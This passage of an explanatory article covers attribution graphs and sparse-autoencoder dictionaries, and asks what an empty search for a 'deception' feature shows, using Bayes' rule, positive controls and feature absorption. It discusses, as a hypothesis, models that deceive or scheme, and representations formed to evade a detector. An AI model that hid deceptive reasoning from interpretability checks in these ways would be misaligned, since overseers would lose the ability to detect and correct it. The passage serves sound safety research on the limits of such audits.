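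- Features active on "Digital" feed features that promote a D as the first of the remaining letters.
- Features active on "Analytics" feed features that promote an A in the next place.
- Features active on "Group" feed features that promote a G in the last place.

Attention carries the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the letter features are active. The letter features feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole, partly through features for "DA" followed by another letter. Each group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, representing information that attention heads carry there without passing through a later MLP. Other features mark that the text is inside an acronym and that its first letter, N, has already appeared. When the researchers suppressed a word's features in the original model, the matching letter features weakened.

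Each step in this account stands for a group of features, called a supernode, that the researchers assembled by hand. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the three belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every mechanism they wanted to show. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents an automatic pipeline that starts by keeping the features that account for 95% of the influence on the output, typically 200–700 out of 600–5,000.

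The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but the model may still use it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

### How much a graph accounts for

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, and some of them come from error nodes. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues first calculate each node's influence on the output. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide by the total going into the target, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The edges of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3 in the table above become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all paths from it to the output. With the edges in a matrix $A$, the sums for all pairs of nodes are

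$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several candidate outputs, each counts in proportion to its probability.

Two scores use these influences to measure how much of the computation goes through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence that can be traced from the embeddings to the output through features alone.

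In a small example graph with one error node, the output "DAG" gets 0.8 of its input from a "say DAG" feature and 0.2 directly from the embedding of "Group". The "say DAG" feature gets half of its input from a "Digital" feature and half from the error node. The "Digital" feature gets all of its input from the embedding of "Digital".

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors |
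|---|---|---|
| output "DAG" | 1 | 1 |
| "say DAG" feature | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "Digital" feature | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 1 |

The completeness score is the weighted average of the last column:

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.4} = \frac{1.8}{2.2} \approx 0.82$$

The embeddings contribute 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 through the two features, for a total of 0.6. The error node contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the replacement score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6. This is lower than the completeness score because the replacement score counts a path that starts at the error node entirely as error, while completeness gives credit for the later steps that run through features. No feature for "Analytics" appears in this graph. The error node may be carrying that word, or the model may not be using it, and neither score distinguishes between these two cases.

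Ameisen and colleagues report similar values for a real graph of the 18-layer model predicting "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via". With the 10-million-feature CLT, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With the same number of features in per-layer transcoders, completeness was 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Longer paths are a likely reason for the lower replacement score. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If about 0.8 of the input comes from features at each step, 2.3 steps preserve about 0.6 of it ($0.8^{2.3}$). At 0.78 per step, 3.7 steps preserve about 0.4. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different prompts.

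A graph can have a high replacement score and still be hard to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons. Including all of them leaves no reconstruction error, so the score is a perfect 1.0, but the graph is far too large to read. With only 10–100 active units, the range used in practice, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons on 30 prompts and another did not.

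The score can also move in the opposite direction from the replacement model's accuracy. In August 2025, researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, published a review of the method. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. A measure of the gap between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

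### Pruning

Researchers rarely read a whole graph, so they prune it first. The pruning procedure ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. These thresholds, which Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand, typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds but first restricts the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory.

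After pruning, the deleted nodes count as errors in the scores. Ameisen and colleagues show this effect with another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 95% to the default removes more than three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. This is a good tradeoff for finding the main path. The full graph is better for finding a particular concept, because pruning adds another way to miss it. A feature can be active and have some effect but still fall below the cutoff.

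### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found this hard to quantify, and the figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. If roughly three attempts in four fail, a graph that shows no planning or deception step is weak evidence that the step didn't happen.

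A successful graph also explains only one run of the model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". They can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have studied many sums together and found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show features for particular combinations of inputs and don't seem to recover the helix. So a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on each prompt and still split a structure that spans many prompts into separate features.

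### Tools that anyone can use

The original graphs came from Anthropic's private models, which outsiders could not examine. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making graphs of open models, and announced it in *Open source circuit tracing*. Anthropic research fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library. A user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The library takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and calculates a graph of the steps leading to them. The user can then prune the graph, label and group its features in a browser, and change their activations to test an explanation. Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B and got the same result.

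The library needs transcoders for every MLP in a model, which limits the models it can cover. The 2026 documentation in PyPI's *circuit-tracer* entry lists these:

| Model | Size in parameters | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | yes | yes |
| Qwen3 | 0.6–14 billion | yes | no |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million–27 billion | yes | no |
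| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | no | yes |

People can make graphs on Neuronpedia without programming, and users had generated more than 7,000 by August 2025. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* added replacement and completeness scores to the display. It also lets users switch between per-layer transcoders and a CLT for Gemma 2 2B. If users can't find a feature for a concept in one dictionary, they can quickly check the other, which may have one.

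The transcoders for Gemma 3 belong to a collection of tools called Gemma Scope 2. Producing the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that wider dictionaries give richer analysis but suggests that users may prefer about 16,000 features per layer to 262,000, because large graphs take so much computation. The smaller dictionaries leave less room for rare concepts. For models without transcoders, *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training a CLT and computing graphs from it.

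### Changes to the design

Since 2025, researchers have changed most parts of the method. Some per-layer transcoders now include a skip connection, an extra linear map from the MLP's input to its output alongside the sparse features. The Gemma Scope 2 team found skip connections strictly beneficial. But the joint review found that on GPT-2 they reduced reconstruction error without improving replacement scores, possibly because the extra map also passes on errors from earlier layers.

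The original method freezes attention. In a larger change, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added sparse, interpretable units for attention, so that a graph can also show why information moved between two positions. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

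*Turn-Averaged SAEs* adapts attribution graphs to conversations by using features that summarise a whole turn instead of a single token. On 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, both scores rose with length. The features may explain longer conversations better, but the paper also suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more feature nodes.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text. It defines graphs with nodes for embeddings, features and outputs but no error nodes, so a reader can't see how much of the computation the features leave out.

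## What follows from not finding a feature

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model deceives its users. She searches a dictionary's labels for words such as "deception" and "lying", looks through the features that are active on 200 prompts, and finds nothing that fits. She could take this non-detection as support for any of four claims:

- The dictionary has no feature for deception.
- Deception was not active in the model on these 200 prompts.
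- The model does not represent deception.
- The model will not deceive anyone.

The last claim is the one that matters for safety, and it is the furthest from what she observed.

### The premises between the four claims

Even the claim about the dictionary rests on the premise that she would have recognised the feature if it had been there. She could miss it because its label is wrong or vague. The concept may also be spread over several features, as when one feature covered words starting with "sta" but left "state" to another, a pattern Kim and colleagues call feature absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also allows a group of units to pick out a concept together, with all of them active whenever the concept is present and at least one inactive whenever it is absent. For example, one feature might respond to false statements,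 including honest mistakes, and another to speakers who know the truth, including honest ones. Only lying would activate both, and neither label would mention lying.

To draw a conclusion about the 200 prompts from the dictionary, she has to assume that the dictionary would have a feature for deception if the model were representing deception on those prompts. But a faint or rare concept can end up in the reconstruction error instead. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without extra assumptions. If deception appeared only in detective stories in the texts behind those activations, a single feature could cover both, and someone would probably label it "crime fiction".

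Claiming that a model doesn't represent deception anywhere also requires prompts that would activate the representation if it existed. Two hundred requests for recipes, for example, would not be enough. Zhao notes that a mechanistic explanation always concerns a particular behaviour and a particular set of examples, and a failure to find one is limited in the same way.

Inferring that a model won't deceive people because it has no representation of deception assumes that it can't deceive them without one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, where a system reliably behaves as if it were following a rule although nothing inside it stands for that rule. A chess program may choose a strong move because it has compared thousands of continuations, without having an internal variable for why the move is strong. A model could likewise mislead people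 through many small habits it picked up separately in training, such as agreeing with them and leaving out bad news.

Méloux and colleagues describe four ways that interpretability research goes wrong. In one of them, researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. Their example is treating a concept that a probe can decode as one that the network computes. Researchers make the same mistake with a negative result when they search feature labels, find nothing, and treat that as evidence about the model's conduct.

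If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, all four hold with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The model might be honest even if a premise fails, so 66% is not the probability that it is honest. To get a probability for any of the claims, she needs to know how likely the claim was before the search, and how likely the search was to find nothing if the claim is true and if it is false.

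### How much an empty search should change

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the concept is present. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the probability of finding nothing when the concept is present. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the probability of finding something when the concept is absent. A search comes up empty through a miss with probability $pm$, and because there was nothing to find with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. After an empty search, the probability that the concept is present is the share of empty searches that are misses:

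$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If 50 of 100 models represent the concept, a search with a miss rate of 40% and no false alarms will find nothing in 20 of those 50 and in all 50 of the others. That makes 70 empty searches, 20 of them misses, so an empty search lowers the probability that a model represents the concept from 50% to about 29%. With a miss rate of 95%, the researcher learns almost nothing from an empty search, because the probability falls only to about 49%.

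| Probability before the search | After, with 5% misses | After, with 40% misses | After, with 95% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 29% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 98% | 99% |

The bottom row is probably the right one for the claim that a large language model represents deception, since any model that represents the world well should represent it. If so, she should still be fairly sure that the concept is there and her search missed it, even if such searches miss only 5% of the time. The claim that deception was active on a particular recipe prompt starts from a much lower probability. The miss rate also differs between the two claims, since a search of 200 recipe prompts might rarely miss what was active on them but still miss most of what the model represents.

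The table optimistically assumes no false alarms. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted the reviews' sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. False alarms weaken an empty result because an empty search multiplies the odds that the feature is present by $m/(1-f)$, where $m$ is the miss rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. With 40% misses and 20% false alarms, an empty search lowers a 50% probability of presence only to 33%. If the false alarm rate is 60% instead, the factor is 1 and an empty search doesn't change the probability at all.

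To check for false alarms, Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. But a random network is an easy comparison because it lacks every concept. A trained model that lacks only the concept in question still has related features that a searcher could mistake for it.

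Repeating a search helps if the searches can fail independently. Two independent searches that each miss a concept 40% of the time will both miss it 16% of the time, so if the concept was equally likely to be present or absent, two empty results lower the probability that it is present to about 14%. Two people reading the same dictionary's labels are not searching independently, because both will miss the concept if the dictionary has no feature for it.

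The same reasoning applies when researchers search by experimenting on the model. Zhao discusses activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the activation may still matter, because the behaviour may depend on several activations together or the copied value may not fit its new context. Removing a component can also have no effect because other pathways compensate.

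### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

When someone argues that a thing doesn't exist because a search failed to find it, people often reply that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Philosophers of science have tested this slogan with the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable under A than under B, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it favours A.

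By that standard the slogan is wrong as a general rule. If finding a feature would be evidence that a concept is present, not finding it must be evidence that the concept is absent, because the probabilities of finding and not finding it add up to 1 under each hypothesis. But a find can be much stronger evidence than an empty search. If a search misses 95% of the concepts that are present and falsely reports 0.1% of those that are absent, a find is 50 times as probable when the concept is present as when it is absent, while an empty search is only 1.05 times as probable when the concept is absent as when it is present. Similarly, a fossil intermediate between two species is good evidence that they share an ancestor, but the lack of one is weak evidence that they don't, because few organisms fossilise.

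The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" does hold in a limiting case, which the physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated with a fishing net. If the net's holes let small fish through, it will catch only large fish whether or not the lake contains small ones. The catch is equally probable in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exactly 1 and the catch is no evidence about small fish. A dictionary trained with a heavy sparsity penalty is close to being such a net for faint concepts. It may hold millions of readable features, but they show only that it catches concepts strong and frequent enough to get a feature.

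If we ignore false alarms, a failed search is evidence that the concept is absent only to the degree that the search would have found it if it were there.

The researcher should also consider the related features she did find. Suppose the dictionary has no feature labelled deception but has several for flattery, bluffing and false alibis. A model with all these features probably represents deception too, so the full result may well be evidence that it does, even though the missing label alone is slight evidence that it doesn't.

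### Estimating the miss rate with positive controls

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the search's miss rate, which researchers can't learn from a failed search alone. They can estimate it with positive controls, which are concepts they know the model represents. They search for these concepts in the same way and count the misses.

Suppose the search detects 20 controls out of 20. The miss rate may still be above zero, since a search that misses one concept in ten would get a perfect score about 12% of the time. If the miss rate is $m$, the chance of 20 detections in a row is $(1-m)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

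$$(1-m)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

If the true miss rate were above 14%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this limit as $3/n$ for $n$ controls without a miss, which is 15% here. It works because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and, for small $m$, $\ln(1-m)$ is close to $-m$.

With a miss rate of 14% and no false alarms, an empty search lowers the probability that the feature is present from 50% to about 12%. Lowering it to 1% would take around 300 controls without a miss. If the search instead misses 8 of 20 controls, the best estimate of the miss rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. The probability that the feature is present after an empty search could then be anywhere from 16% to 39%.

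The limit carries over to a new concept only if the controls resemble it in the ways that affect detection:

- **Rarity.** The names of twenty large cities occur constantly in a dictionary's training data. A concept that occurs on one token in a million may never get a feature.
- **Strength.** Controls that the prompts state outright are a poor guide to something the model represents weakly in the background.
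- **Form.** A concept that has one direction and a common English name is easier to find than one that the model stores as a circle or spreads over several features.

A mixed set of controls can hide the problem. Suppose 15 of the 20 controls are common concepts and 5 are rare, and the target is rare. Only the 5 rare controls are directly relevant, and detecting all 5 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. If the target feature was as likely to be present as absent before the search, the probability that it is present could still be as high as 31% after the search finds nothing, compared with 12% when all 20 controls are counted.

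The search also has to be as thorough for the concept in question as for the controls. Someone who knows that a control is present will keep looking until they find it, and may give up sooner on a concept that might not exist. Mixing the controls with absent concepts, without telling the searchers which are which, removes this bias. So do blind audits, in which one team looks for a behaviour that another has planted. Finally, finding ordinary controls doesn't show that the search would find a representation that formed under pressure from a detector, because whatever made that representation hard to detect did not affect the controls.

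### The hope of listing every feature

If researchers had the full list of a model's features, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic discussed in 2022, they would not need to estimate a miss rate. Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety researchers would like to establish that a model will never lie on any input, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar inputs. A complete set of features would give them something finite to check that in some sense covers everything the model does, though Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

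The usual name for this is enumerative safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes it as the ambitious dream of a complete list of features that would explain a model's computations and so guarantee that it won't behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later expressed a related hope that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and to find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

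If the list of features is complete and correctly labelled, $m$ in Bayes' rule is zero, and an empty search rules the concept out. Concluding that the model is safe also requires assuming that harmless features can't combine into something dangerous. All three assumptions are hard to establish.

It isn't clear how anyone would know that a list of features was complete. Even a dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly can miss features the model uses. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would reconstruct every activation but have no feature for red. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for each training example, which would reproduce them all but explain nothing about a new input.

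In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. One reader replied that 99.9% would be enough, because researchers could run only the part they understood and leave out anything hiding in the rest. This would avoid the need for a complete list of features, but it depends on what counts as understanding. The reply was that an SAE's reconstruction can carry hidden information through the exact strengths of its features, or through features that don't quite mean what people think. Another reader estimated that the best explanations so far account for roughly 20–50% of the small parts of models they address.

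Labelling every feature correctly is hard at this scale. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary has about 12 million active features, so if 99.9% of their labels were right, about 12,000 would still be wrong, and a single wrong label could hide the feature that matters. People would have to leave most of the labelling to AI systems, and Olah worried about whether a model could be trusted to help audit the safety of other models.

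The premise about combinations may be the weakest. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability* objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours rather than individual features. Features for flattery, urgency and a user's savings are each harmless, but a model could combine them to defraud someone. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. Olah hoped that features would fall into families, such as features for the same word in many languages, so that people could understand them at a higher level. That would leave fewer things to check, but the features in the fraud example come from unrelated families. The same concern came up in the discussion of Nanda's essay, where the worry was that even if a model is 99.9% understood, nobody knows what may emerge from many pieces that make sense individually.

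Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete understanding. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Leo Gao defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that understanding a mechanism helps most when behaviour alone can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, but sees room for measurable progress in this.

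A commenter on Gao's essay objected that narrowing the goal to one question at a time doesn't make it attainable, because answering even one question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. On this view, being certain that one concept is absent takes as much knowledge as understanding the whole model. A researcher who will accept a probability needs only a starting estimate and error rates measured on similar concepts.

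## Searches for concepts the model is known to have

Researchers have measured some of these error rates by searching dictionaries for concepts that a model demonstrably has, such as the boroughs of London or the first letter of a word. The searches miss many of these concepts. In some cases the dictionary never learned a feature for the concept. In others, the feature stays inactive on some texts where the concept is present, or the concept is spread over many features. The cause determines whether a larger dictionary, different training data or a different way of searching would have helped.

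### Rare concepts and weak concepts

The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder explains why it leaves some concepts out. Take a concept that is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$, and suppose that its direction is at right angles to every other concept's. If the dictionary has no feature for it, the squared error on each of those tokens is $a^2$. If the dictionary has a feature for it that is active with strength $s$, the loss is

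$$(a-s)^2 + \lambda s$$

This is lowest at $s = a - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Having the feature therefore saves

$$a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

on each token with the concept, or $p\,(a-\lambda/2)^2$ averaged over all tokens. If $a$ is $\lambda/2$ or less, the formula for the best strength gives zero or a negative number. A feature can't have a negative strength, so it does best to stay inactive and saves nothing.

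With $\lambda = 0.2$, as in the Texas and chess example, four concepts might compare like this:

| Concept | Strength | Occurrences per million tokens | Saving per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| common and strong | 1 | 1,000 | 810 |
| common and weak | 0.15 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| rare and strong | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| common and very weak | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0 |

A dictionary with room for only one of these concepts should learn the common, strong one. With room for three, it should learn the first three rows. No dictionary size would be enough for the last row, because a feature for that concept never lowers the loss. A larger dictionary therefore recovers rare concepts but not ones below the threshold. Lowering $\lambda$ would recover some of the weak ones, but it would also make more features active per token. The strength of a real concept also varies from token to token, so a dictionary can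 have a feature for a concept and still miss its weak occurrences.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analysed a similar model. When every concept has the same strength, a dictionary with $N$ features does best by learning the $N$ most frequent concepts. Both calculations assume that directions don't overlap, which is false for a language model in superposition. They therefore give a guide to what training favours, but don't predict exactly which features a dictionary will have.

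Newer designs partly fix this problem. Some JumpReLU dictionaries use a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength. Learning a concept then lowers the loss by $p\,(a^2-\lambda)$ if $a$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$, but learning a weaker concept still doesn't lower it.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues published the best-known test of a dictionary's coverage in May 2024. They confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features.

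To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet described what activated each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A borough therefore counted as missing if the dictionary had no feature for it, if its feature was not among the five most active, or if the description was too vague. The 40% is the miss rate of the whole search, and the share of boroughs without a feature may be lower. The whole-search rate is the useful one for someone running the same kind of search. The earlier example, in which an empty search lowered a 50% probability only to 29%, also used this rate.

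Templeton and colleagues then tested whether frequency explained the gaps. They took 100–200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the dictionary's training data. Often-mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below

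$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

where live features are those that aren't dead. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live features, this is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The smallest had about a million live features, so its threshold was near one in a million. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features in total but could reach concepts only about 11 times rarer, because so many of its features were dead.

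By this rule, a dictionary needs around a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The training data must also grow in proportion to the number of features if a concept has to appear a fixed number of times before a dictionary learns it. The counts behind the rule are somewhat noisy because, for example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

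A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the missing boroughs may have been represented by such combinations, which a search for one feature per borough would not find.

Later work confirmed that larger dictionaries recover concepts that smaller ones lack. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding features that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so these features carried information it lacked. Adding features that closely resembled existing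 ones tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

Dead features still limit the benefit of a larger dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 66,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. The share of live features fell from 76% in the smaller dictionary to 52% in the larger one, so four times the features gave only 2.7 times as many live ones.

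### When a specific feature takes over a general one

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely, which is called feature splitting. In the neighbourhood that Templeton and colleagues examined, the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting is mostly harmless to a search, because someone looking for San Francisco will probably recognise at least some of the eleven.

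Feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along one coordinate and the word "short" along another. Ignoring the rest of their meaning, most S-words then have the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1). The obvious dictionary has one feature per coordinate. Both features are active on "short", and with $\lambda = 0.2$ each contributes a loss of $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4 = 0.19$, for a total of 0.38.

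Training can lower the total loss by pointing the "short" feature along (1, 1), so that it also covers the first letter. The activation (1, 1) has length 1.41, so using this feature alone leaves a loss of 0.2 × 1.41 − 0.01 ≈ 0.27. The "starts with S" feature must then stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain the S direction twice. An encoder vector of (1, −1) keeps it inactive, since its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) but 0 with (1, 1). The "starts with S" feature is now active on other words starting with S but not on "short".

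Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first produced this effect in artificial data with four concepts at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one concept occurred only together with a more common one, the feature for the common concept did not activate whenever the rarer one was present.

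"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. The task is a good positive control because anyone can check the answer for every word. The researchers trained a probe for each letter and compared it with the dictionary feature that matched it best. In one dictionary for the fourth layer, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But the feature was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

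Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as feature 6510's, but the feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Removing it reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once the part of feature 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction was taken out, removing the rest had no significant effect, so for this word the information that mattered for answering "S" was the first-letter information in the "short" feature.

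Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features per token, so enlarging a dictionary to recover rare concepts can make its general features less reliable. Their measure probably undercounts absorption because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one specific feature clearly dominates.

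A researcher who searches the labels for deception might find a convincing "deception" feature and still be falsely reassured. That feature could fail to activate on a prompt about insurance fraud because a feature for insurance fraud has absorbed that case. The researcher would know that the model can represent deception, but would conclude that it wasn't doing so on that prompt.

### How often a feature responds when it should

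Testing for absorption requires a list of cases where a feature ought to be active, such as all words starting with S. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without such a list. They gave 15 texts that activated a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity. Sensitivity is close to recall, but it is measured against what the feature usually responds to rather than a concept the researcher chose beforehand.

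Most features did well. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 features, and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. But some features with good labels did poorly. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 in one of the million-feature dictionaries, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

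To check whether the language model had written bad examples, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's usual texts, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features rather than to bad examples.

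These averages are probably too optimistic for rare concepts. Tian and colleagues kept only features for which they could find 15 examples in two million tokens, and dropped those that stopped responding when they shortened the examples. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger in all seven types they compared, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to avoid problems that come with larger dictionaries.

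In September 2026 Huang and colleagues identified a different cause in TopK dictionaries, which have no sparsity penalty and keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each activation. Rewording the text changes the scores slightly, so a feature just above the cutoff can fall below it. With a larger $k$, the cutoff is further down the ranking, where the scores are closer together.

They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 for every combination of three sizes and three budgets, and measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The results for their rarer features, averaged over the three sizes, were as follows.

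| Features allowed to be active | Sensitivity of rarer features | Texts with almost no gap at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference to the scores for rare features, which averaged 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 across the budgets for dictionaries with about 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 features. Common features stayed above 0.95 as the size and the budget grew together. Reconstruction error fell as the budget grew, so choosing a dictionary by that measure would have favored those with the least reliable rare features. Huang and colleagues defined rare features as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. They left out anything less frequent, which would exclude a feature for a London borough by a wide margin.

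Tian and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern, with average sensitivity falling as dictionaries grew and rising with the number of active features. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features that passed their filters and used newly written texts. Huang and colleagues looked separately at rarer features, used paraphrases, and averaged the activations of each text into a single vector. Neither result gives a general rule for choosing a dictionary, so a researcher who needs a recall figure should measure it on the dictionary in question.

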